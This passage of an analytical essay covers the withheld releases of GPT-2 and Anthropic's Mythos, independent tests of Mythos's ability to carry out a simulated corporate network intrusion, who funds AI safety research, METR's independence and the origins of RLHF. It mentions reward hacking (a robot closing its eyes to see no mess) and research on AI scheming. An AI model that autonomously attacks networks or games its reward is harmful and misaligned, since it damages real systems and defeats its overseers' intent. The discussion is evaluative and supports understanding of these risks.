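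In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it couldn't know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by training GPT-2 further on extremist writing until it produced propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI knew of nobody who had actually misused the model this way. OpenAI's statement carries some weight because evidence of misuse would have vindicated the company.

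### How the GPT-2 decision looks now

The full GPT-2 did no known harm in 2019, and it is very weak by today's standards. Lungo's *Mythical monster* (2026) points out that developers have since built far more powerful models "without unleashing Armageddon". But OpenAI had predicted cheap fake text, not Armageddon. That was a reasonable concern, although GPT-2 was too weak to cause much of the harm. It was still a concern in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, where more researchers worried about AI-assisted false information than about powerful AI with the wrong goals.

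Withholding the model did not keep the technology secret. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version five times as large. Vanya Cohen, who built an open copy, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that the secrecy slowed research on detecting fake text more than it slowed imitators, because such models were the best tools for recognising their own output.

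OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 influenced what other people published. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI held back their own largest models for a time. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, had announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers. Oren Etzioni, the Allen Institute's chief executive, praised the gradual release but doubted that it needed so much fanfare, a view that still seems fair.

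There is reasonable evidence that the belief came before the interest in GPT-2's case. Almost a year before the model was announced, OpenAI's charter said that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. The staff also had reason to be startled by GPT-2. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) describes how its writer, a former OpenAI intern, searched the output of a dialogue system in late 2016 for one sentence that sounded plausible. GPT-2, by contrast, wrote a whole story about unicorns that spoke English.

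Withholding GPT-2 lost OpenAI academic goodwill but no sales, because it had no product based on the model, and the decision brought it worldwide coverage. Outsiders confirmed that the model's text was convincing, but not that anyone was misusing it. Observers with no stake in OpenAI disagreed about the decision. Either a cynical or a sincere company might have done the same, so we can infer little about OpenAI's motive.

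### Who got Mythos, and when

Amodei says that Anthropic first had models of the Mythos class in February 2026. Outsiders learned of Mythos through a leak, which thezvi discussed in *AI #162* before any official announcement. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". It said it was restricting the model to "a limited group of critical industry partners" (quoted in Techbargains6, 2026) to give them time to prepare. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the partners would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

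The first group consisted of 11 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, according to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*. In May, Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem* put the number at a few dozen. Anthropic widened access in June by releasing Mythos 5, a slightly stronger successor with tighter safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

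Unauthorised users from an online forum got into Mythos in April despite Anthropic's restrictions, as thezvi noted in *AI #165*. The software blog Tech Trenches says they got in on the day of the announcement. This reduces how much the restrictions can have protected anyone, though it doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere.

### What outsiders found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no shares in Anthropic, published the main independent check, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, about a week after the announcement. The institute built a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to complete control, and estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model,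 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Three successes in ten attempts is a small number. If the two models were equally good and three of their twenty attempts succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos's about one time in ten by chance. The average number of steps is better evidence, because every attempt contributes to it. A later test also supports the finding. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version of Mythos finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which the first version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10.

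The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute had also given the model access to the network at the start. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

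Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, separates finding flaws in software from writing code that exploits a known flaw, two skills that Anthropic had claimed together. For the second skill, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Even the low end of that range supports Anthropic's claim.

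The evidence that Mythos greatly improved on earlier models at finding flaws is weaker. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and they might have found many of the same ones with an older model and an equal budget. Curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, is a harder test because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos did better than the earlier tools.

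### What Gary Marcus disputes

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, called the Mythos announcement overblown two days after it appeared. According to ClawdBytes (2026), his May essay, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, was aimed at a METR graph that showed Mythos completing software tasks that take people 16 hours. The essay is often set against the British test, which measured something different. According to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, he thinks the graph sets a low bar by counting a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. He adds that software tasks don't represent intelligence in general, and that some of the gains may come from conventional programming tools attached to the model.

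These are good reasons not to infer human-level intelligence from the graph, but most of them matter less for computer security. A program that breaks into a company's network does harm even if it lacks general intelligence or had help from ordinary software tools.

Reliability is the objection that carries over best, since 3 in 10 is even lower than the bar Marcus criticises. How much it matters depends on whether failure is costly. An accountant who gets the books right 30% of the time is useless. An attacker who succeeds 30% of the time and can try five times will get in at least once with probability

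$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%,$$

if the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures. Against a network with alert defenders the first failure may be the last attempt. Marcus's point is therefore strongest for well-defended targets, which the British test didn't cover, and weak for the small companies and neglected systems that it did.

### What the delay cost

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, criticised Anthropic's conduct over a draft safety law. Amodei answered with a list of nine decisions that he said had cost the company money. One was keeping Mythos from general release between February and June. He said that by doing so "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He was defending his record, so he had reason to make the loss look large.

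The evidence supports the claim that Anthropic had a lead. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, which suggests a lead of about four months over the nearest rival. In October Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws, eight months after Anthropic first had such a model. If a lead lasts four to eight months, four months is at least half of it. These figures cover only computer security, and Anthropic's lead in other uses may have been smaller.

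It is more doubtful that Anthropic sacrificed the whole four months. Any developer spends some weeks testing a finished model, and only Anthropic knows how long that testing would have taken without the worry about cyberattacks. The June release came nine weeks after the April announcement, when the model was ready for outside partners. Mythos is also larger than Anthropic's earlier models, so if the company lacked the computing power to run it for everyone, it gave up less than it seems.

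Anthropic also kept using Mythos itself while withholding it from customers. Its documentation suggested that the model made technical staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that figure, but even a much smaller gain would have helped the company build its next models. Anthropic gave up sales of its best product, but withholding it probably did little to reduce the company's research lead.

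Those sales may have been large. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) says Anthropic was losing billions in revenue, though 80,000 Hours is a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism and is sympathetic to AI safety. Anthropic's valuation meanwhile rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. This rise doesn't show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, because investors knew the model existed and would go on sale eventually, so a few lost months would hardly change how they valued the company.

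Amodei has also said that Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and did not release it for fear of starting a race. He told an interviewer that this delay was "very commercially expensive" and probably lost Anthropic the lead among consumers, as NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT* reports. The delay also supports the view that Anthropic's belief came before its commercial interest, since the company acted on the same concern when it was much smaller and had no product on sale.

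### What the publicity was worth

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of marketing by fear. He compared it to a company that announces it has built a bomb and then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million, if it accepts you as a customer. Anthropic was at first giving its partners credits of up to that amount, not charging them. But partners who start with free credits can become paying customers, and Altman's comparison describes that later business fairly well. Willison (2026) cites Drew Breunig's observation that in the British test, the model got further the more computation the testers paid for. If that holds in practice, a company that wants secure software must spend more on looking for flaws than its attackers do, and Anthropic sells access to a model that can look for them.

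Altman was also a competitor of Anthropic. His own company, OpenAI, gave its GPT-5.4-Cyber model a similar limited release that month, as thezvi notes in *AI #164*. In the interview where he mocked Anthropic, Altman said that some very dangerous models would need different kinds of release.

Mint's columnist expected Anthropic to gain politically as well. The company was suing the Pentagon over the military use of its models, and the columnist thought the power of Mythos would help Amodei repair relations with the Trump administration. But in August the investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei's warnings had fuelled an American backlash against AI, particularly data centres, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). Amodei blamed the backlash on a wider loss of trust in companies and governments. If Baker is right, the warnings make it harder to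 build the data centres that AI models run on, even if they also help sell the models.

The blog Tech Trenches bases its case on timing. It treats GPT-2, Mythos and Anthropic's delay of a training run in November 2026 as one pattern, and says that every warning in 2026 fell "next to a product launch or a financing event". The author concedes that he can't prove anyone planned this. The financing dates he gives fit Mythos badly, since its announcement came 54 days after Anthropic closed one funding round on 12 February and 51 days before it announced the next on 28 May. Anthropic did launch Claude Opus 4.7 the week after the Mythos announcement, but it launched models so often in 2026 that few dates would have avoided a launch.

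### Why all three can be true

Critics and defenders of Anthropic both tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the danger was real, whether withholding the model cost the company anything, and whether the publicity helped it. A restaurant that closes for a week after finding a bad batch of oysters keeps its customers from getting sick and loses a week's takings, but it may gain a reputation for care that brings in more diners later. The oysters were bad even if closing helped the business, and the owner could still have considered the restaurant's reputation despite losing the takings.

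Cost and publicity are in fact connected. If companies could win customers just by announcing that their products were dangerous, they would all do it, and buyers would soon stop listening. Keeping the product off the market makes the warning believable because it loses sales. Let $L$ be the profit a company loses by waiting, $P$ the value of the publicity, and $S$ the amount it would pay to avoid the harm. A company that cares only about sales and publicity waits when $P > L$. A company that also wants to avoid the harm waits when

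$$P + S > L.$$

If waiting lost Anthropic $3 billion and brought publicity worth $1 billion (both figures are invented), then it would have waited only if it valued avoiding the harm at $2 billion or more. If the publicity was worth $4 billion, it would have waited anyway, and we couldn't infer anything about its concern from the decision. The value it placed on avoiding harm would also include avoiding the lawsuits and disgrace that would follow if criminals used the model to shut down a hospital, so even a high value wouldn't reflect conscience alone.

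Mythos posed a real danger, at least to weakly defended systems. By withholding it, Anthropic probably lost a lot of sales and gained a lot of publicity. Nobody outside the company can say which was larger, so the lost sales are only moderate evidence of sincerity. OpenAI lost almost no sales by withholding GPT-2 and gained considerable publicity, so we can infer almost nothing about its motives in 2019 from that decision.

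## Who pays for AI safety research, and what the money selects

AI developers fund their own in-house safety research. Outside these companies, AI safety research depends mostly on a small group of donors, many with ties to effective altruism. Critics say these donors decide what the field studies.

One of the largest funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, Coefficient has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to non-profits, universities and individual researchers preparing for very powerful AI. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, which the article discloses. The Survival and Flourishing Fund directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn,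 a co-founder of Skype. The FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, joined them in 2022 but dissolved when the exchange went bankrupt that year.

Governments contribute too, though Transformer says that US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, who studies the AI safety community, said on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the community's philanthropies had helped set up grant pools of about $20 million at the National Science Foundation. If so, some public money also reflects the donors' priorities.

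These are small sums beside what developers spend. The Transformer article dates from late 2025, so Coefficient's $205 million covers roughly two years, or about $100 million a year. According to the same article, the computing to train one frontier model in 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so two years of Coefficient's AI grants would cover one such model at best. Townhall's column on regulatory capture estimates that Anthropic alone lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025. That is about 50 to 70 times Coefficient's total, though it reflects all of the company's activities, not just safety research. The column also says that Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety "advocacy", without explaining what it counts as advocacy.

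If a researcher at a non-profit costs $200,000 a year including overheads (an invented figure), $100 million would pay for 500 researchers for a year. At $400,000, the salary Ahmed mentions for alignment work at Anthropic, it would pay for 250. Donors can therefore have great influence over research at non-profits and universities, but they can't outbid the companies for staff. Transformer reports that the average doctoral student in computer science receives about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. If money influences AI safety research, developers' money should influence it at least as much as donors' money.

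### Steering without orders

Donors can shape a field by choosing which topics to fund, and they rarely need to tell anyone what to conclude. If a foundation invites proposals on whether AI models deceive their users, a researcher who had planned to study errors in medical chatbots might rewrite her project around deception to apply. Nobody has interfered with her findings, but the field gets a paper on deception instead of one on medical errors.

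Fellowships do the same thing earlier in a career. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, who teach what they work on. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years. Transformer says that a close circle of donors aligned with effective altruism pays for MATS and similar programmes. Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society, which researches the social effects of technology, says that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits also spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. He was speaking in Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), a podcast interview with several critics of the field.

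Career advice costs even less to provide. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, recommends problems that are important, tractable and neglected, and its job board has listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as in government. Ahmed objects that the charity called AI safety neglected when it began promoting the field, but that the field is no longer neglected. The charity's publicity may also affect what kind of person enters the field. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises outlets such as the 80,000 Hours podcast for celebrating researchers and overlooking people who build organisations.

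Small preferences add up when the same circle runs several stages of a career. Suppose that equal numbers of people enter the field believing that catastrophe is likely and that it is unlikely. At each of four stages (a fellowship, a first grant, a job and a promotion) 50% of the worried group get through and 40% of the others. The ratio between the groups at the end is

$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.4}\right)^4 \approx 2.4,$$

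so the worried people make up about 71% of those who remain. No single committee was badly biased, and each could truthfully say that it rejected many worried applicants. (The percentages are invented, and a real gap could favour either group.)

The best-documented complaint about a particular topic concerns mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a neural network reaches its answers by examining its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest misguided and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. He has some interest in where the grants go, since his own organisation has other priorities. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, academics who work on the subject, explained its popularity in a 2024 paper: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free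 pizza." But a large employer can also drop a fashionable topic. Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of this work in the week Transformer published its article.

AI companies can influence which research gets done by controlling what their staff may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. A former OpenAI researcher said that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. These accounts count against the theory that developers amplify fear to sell their products, and fit the view that commercial pressure makes them play down danger, at least in research papers. The evidence is thin, since it comes from anonymous former staff of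 one company. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalls being fairly well insulated from commercial demands, although he suspects that this has become harder.

### How Ahmed and colleagues studied the field

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a paper by Ahmed and her co-authors in *First Monday*, examines the social, intellectual and organisational habits that keep the AI safety community going. It describes the field as an epistemic community, meaning a group that shares both values and ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed says they began with the FTX Future Fund and what it supported, and also looked early on at 80,000 Hours. She has also interviewed people in the field and found most of them very earnest. This suggests that any bias comes from who enters the field, not from people saying things they don't believe.

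The study describes four mechanisms:

- Online community-building brings people in through web forums and career advice.
- Forecasting produces estimates of when powerful AI will arrive, which give the work its urgency.
- Research papers circulate on the community's own forums, often without peer review, and other members build on them quickly.
- Prize competitions offer money for answers to questions that the organisers choose.

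Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, and bring the community's ideas with them. Some people encountered the community only through its funding. Ahmed told Hendrix that the Future Fund had paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching and do research, and that the professors saw this as an ordinary grant and didn't ask what project it served.

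The study is better at showing how the community reproduces itself than at showing how much difference this makes. Other academic fields also have conferences, prizes, mentors and informal career advice. Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately left parallel communities such as AI ethics out of their analysis, so their study cannot show whether AI safety is unusually closed. It also cannot show what members would have believed without the forums and fellowships. A description of a campus group does not distinguish members it selected, who joined because they already feared AI, from members it persuaded after they joined.

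The study's own publication shows that critics can form closed circles too. Contributors to the special issue reviewed one another's work. Jenna Burrell, who edited the issue with Metcalf, said she had gathered papers about power in AI that had been hard to publish elsewhere. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had found such papers too negative about the research community or too general. He took this as a sign that computer scientists resist criticism, though some of the reviewers may have been right.

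Ahmed also said in 2024 that the people who want to stop AI development until proper safeguards exist are "not particularly well funded". This doesn't fit the usual charge against the donors, because donors trying to buy as much alarm as possible should have funded those people first. Donors seem instead to have favoured technical work that could continue alongside AI development, much of it at the companies themselves.

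### What the FTX collapse tested

The bankruptcy of FTX in November 2022 was close to an experiment on whether funders set research topics. When Ahmed and her co-authors were starting their study, she asked them why it would be worth doing if the whole community dissolved by 2023. By 2024, she found that the opposite had happened. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), an analysis of papers at ten AI conferences, found that the share of papers about safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4% between 2020 and 2025, a period that includes FTX's collapse.

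So the field did not depend on Bankman-Fried, but it may still have depended on donors like him. Coefficient and Tallinn shared many of his concerns, so a group that lost its FTX grant could apply to them without changing its subject. Researchers' choices without that kind of money would become visible only if several such donors left at once or changed their minds.

The effect of losing the FTX fund is harder to measure because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX went bankrupt, which brought new students, attention and money to everything connected with AI. We can therefore learn little about that effect from the growth of the whole field. A fairer comparison would be between topics that relied heavily on FTX and topics that hardly did. Suppose, again with invented figures, that FTX supplied 80% of the money for one topic and 10% for another, and that over the next two years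 the number of researchers grew by 10% in the first and 60% in the second. ChatGPT would have increased growth in both, so the gap of 50 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the effect of losing FTX's money. Even then, other donors might have chosen not to replace that money because they thought the first topic unpromising.

The effect of losing a grant also depends on what it paid for. A professor whose grant paid for a term free of teaching goes back to the classroom and may continue the same research more slowly. An organisation that relied on FTX for its payroll has to find another donor or dismiss people. A collapse like FTX's is therefore harder on independent non-profits than on universities.

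### Gebru and Torres on where the ideas came from

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the ideas came before the money. In the same special issue of First Monday, they trace the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most kinds of thinking, to overlapping movements they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four look forward, in different ways, to enhanced humans, new kinds of minds, settlement of space or the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Rationalism here means the community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

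Gebru and Torres say that this way of thinking is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and benefiting humanity helps the builders escape accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which can be tested for safety, instead of a machine meant to do everything.

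Torres, who spent ten years in these circles and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix that the profit motive explains perhaps half of the race to build AGI, or less. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were long involved in the movement before they co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 because it saw a chance to make money. On this account, people with strong beliefs about AGI started the companies and then found investors. This agrees with what Amodei, Altman and Musk said in public before they ran AI companies. It also limits the claim that funders decide what gets studied, because the funders often already held these beliefs.

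The genealogy has drawn sharp objections. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, concedes that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share. But people who share these assumptions can disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky wants AI research halted indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if AI is delayed, and Gebru and Torres put both under the same heading. Brennan compares this to telling a medieval peasant that Republicans and Democrats agree because both accept elections. That would surprise the peasant, but it wouldn't help him predict how either party will vote. Torres grants that many people working at the AI companies reject these ideas or have never heard of them.

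Brennan also disputes how much the philosophy affects what donors do. Torres worries that longtermists would sacrifice living people for trillions who might exist later. If large donors followed this reasoning fully, they would fund only the prevention of extinction. Open Philanthropy instead spread its grants across causes, including charities that mainly help people alive today. Brennan thinks the disagreement is mostly about facts. People who expect AI to threaten humanity within thirty years will worry about it whether or not they care about the distant future, while people who don't expect this will worry more about climate change.

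The charge about eugenics is harder to connect with present research. Silva uses it to explain why AI safety papers almost never deal with racism. But the same pattern would appear if researchers who study racism sent their papers to AI ethics conferences instead, so it is weak evidence of eugenic origins. An idea's origins also can't show that it is false, any more than a speaker's motive can. Statisticians, for example, still use methods that eugenicists invented. The history does give people a good reason to ask whose harms the field's founders were likely to overlook.

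### Donors who own shares

Some of the same people fund AI safety groups and invest in Anthropic. Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Tallinn, and that Moskovitz took part. An EA Forum page matches this announcement and adds that Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million. Erick Erickson's Townhall column wrongly says that Moskovitz led the $124 million round, which was Anthropic's first. Erickson says that Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote nearly all of the column.

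| Donor | Channel for grants | Early investment in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Survival and Flourishing Fund | led the first round, joined the next |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures | joined the first round |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | FTX Future Fund | led the second round |

The overlap therefore covers all three private funders described above. Townhall goes further and says that "the people who own Anthropic" fund the movement demanding its regulation. This overstates the donors' position, since Anthropic has since raised far larger sums from other investors. It also leaves out a simple explanation, which is that someone who wants a careful company among the leaders has reason both to give to safety groups and to invest in a company that promises caution. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, seven years before Anthropic's first funding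 round, so his concern predates his investment.

A sincere donor can still have a conflict of interest, and this one could be large. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a hypothetical investor with 1% of the company would have a stake worth $9.65 billion. If a law raised the company's value by 1%, the investor would gain about $96 million, or nearly a year of Coefficient's AI grants. If the law slowed Anthropic down and cut its value by 1%, the investor would lose the same amount. Whether the investor would gain or lose from a particular law depends on how it would affect Anthropic compared with its rivals.

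The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 shows how hard a funder's motives can be to judge. Tallinn had already invested in Anthropic, and a pause would have restricted the company's research, which counts against the theory that he funds groups like the institute to enrich himself. But a pause would also have given Anthropic and Musk's new company time to catch up with OpenAI.

A stock-market listing lets such donors sell their shares and give away the proceeds. Coefficient's entire $205 million is only about a fiftieth of that hypothetical 1% stake, so a few generous shareholders could become the largest funders in the field. Donors who keep most of their shares and give a little each year still have a financial interest in Anthropic's success, unlike donors who have sold everything. The groups that expect next year's gift share that interest less directly.

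### Whether METR is independent

David Sacks has complained that METR, the non-profit that tests frontier models, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR's independence became a practical question in September 2026, when Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and named METR as the kind of group he had in mind.

METR has close ties to AI developers and funders. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier developers, and that it has hired people from Coefficient, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The centre's founder, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient.

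These facts show that METR belongs to the same professional and social circle as the safety staff of several developers and the field's largest donors, which is a somewhat different charge from the one Sacks makes. METR is linked to Anthropic's investors mainly through Coefficient, whose chief donor bought Anthropic shares in 2021. Christiano's former employer is Anthropic's main competitor. None of this shows that Anthropic pays METR or has a say in its findings, which many people would take "a lack of independence" to mean. On this evidence, METR is more like an auditor who used to work with the finance director than one whose fee depends on the result, though a shareholder might reasonably object to both.

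Bias could run in either direction. An evaluator with friends at Anthropic might understate the danger of its models, while one who has spent years worrying about AI might report alarming abilities on weak evidence. Sacks accuses Anthropic of exaggerating danger for its own benefit, so on his view a friendly evaluator would exaggerate too. Safety advocates have more reason to fear leniency. If METR's results were consistently higher or lower than those of evaluators with other loyalties, that would be better evidence of bias than its staff's previous jobs.

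Such evaluators are hard to find, because few people know how to test a frontier model and most who do learned at the companies or the non-profits around them. Governments recruit from the same small pool, as Christiano's career shows. Evaluators can at least declare their shares and family ties, and two teams with different backers can test the same model. Ahmed says the field has been bad at disclosure, and that she and her colleagues saw forum posts advising people not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. Transformer was an exception when it disclosed its funding from Coefficient in an article that criticised Coefficient's circle and named METR as an example. The article is hard to reconcile with the idea that the donor's money buys silence, though one article doesn't prove that grantees are free to criticise.

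### A small circle that reads its own work

AI safety researchers' isolation from academia was not entirely their choice. Until recently, most academics considered the study of existential risk from AI very fringe, according to David Krueger, who later became a professor at the University of Montreal. Saphra compares their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. With little support from universities, the community found its own donors, trained its own newcomers and published on its own forums, chiefly LessWrong and the more selective AI Alignment Forum.

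This arrangement has advantages. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is also in poor condition, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT. Many researchers outside AI safety now post their papers online before review too, but AI safety work differs in who reads it. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, and working professionally on alignment isn't enough. Krueger reported in 2023 that one reason researchers outside universities gave for avoiding ordinary machine-learning conferences was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

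Saving time this way can make mistakes harder to notice. Transformer describes a paper by researchers who fear that studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, may repeat the errors of scientists who tried to teach apes language fifty years ago. Worried researchers may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, and a small, overlapping group of authors who all expect powerful AI soon will be slow to correct one another. The critics want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

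There is a little direct evidence on how often anyone checks such claims. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central result. Ten papers is a very small sample. When a researcher finds no cases among $n$ papers, a standard upper limit for the true share (the Wilson 95% interval) is

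$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2} = \frac{3.84}{13.84} \approx 27.8\%.$$

Finding no independent checks in ten papers would therefore not be very surprising even if more than a quarter of alignment papers had them. Navaie judged all ten papers alone, and the pilot included no papers from the rest of machine learning, where independent checks may be just as rare. Nine of the ten papers seriously discussed their own limitations, so the researchers were not simply careless, but none of the ten pointed to an outsider who had tried to check the work.

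## Human feedback training: a safety method that became a product method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people prefer. It came out of this small research community, where researchers who worried about advanced AI worked on it as a safety method. Companies then used it to turn raw language models into chatbots that people pay for. It is therefore a good case for the claim that commercial interests decide which safety work flourishes.

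### From a cleaning robot to ChatGPT

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out a research agenda on accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Dario Amodei was then at Google Brain, and his co-authors included Paul Christiano. They described five problems with the help of an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
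- Reward hacking: the robot earns reward when it sees no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: people can't check every decision, so the robot must learn from a few checks that a stray phone isn't rubbish.
- Safe exploration: the robot tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that were safe in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

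Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) addresses scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system when people can check only a small part of its work. Amodei and colleagues suggested training a model to predict how a person would judge a robot's work, so that a few careful human judgements could guide a lot of training.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* fits badly with the claim that fear framing defines the field. It says that accidents can be discussed without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. It also predicts that solving these problems would make AI systems more useful. Some of its authors worried about catastrophe and may have chosen this tone to win over sceptical colleagues, but that would mean they thought talk of catastrophe would hurt their cause. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024)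 criticises the agenda on different grounds. It matches three of the problems to real cases and looks for aspects of those cases that the technical framework leaves out.

A year after the agenda appeared, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that the idea worked in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. From 900 such choices, which took less than an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to define with a formula. On eight standard robot tasks, 700 human choices did nearly as well as training on the true score, though results on Atari games were more mixed. The method was also cheap. The researchers estimated that 5,000 choices would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about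 $25 for the computing.

Christiano had wanted from the start to apply the method to language models, and his colleagues at OpenAI finished a first version in 2019. In 2022 OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback to follow instructions. It reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in a similar way for conversation. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

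### How the training works

For a language model, the method has three steps:

1. Collect comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. Fit a reward model. Developers train a second network to give each answer a score, so that the answers people picked tend to score higher.
3. Train the language model against the reward model. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

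The second step needs a rule that connects scores with choices. Christiano and colleagues used one that statisticians had published in 1952 and that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}.$$

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is $e^3/(e^3+e^2)$, or about 73%. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so 10 and 9 give the same result. If people choose A nine times out of ten, training widens the gap to about 2.2, which raises the prediction to 90%.

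The penalty in the third step came with the later work on language models. The quantity that the model learns to maximise is

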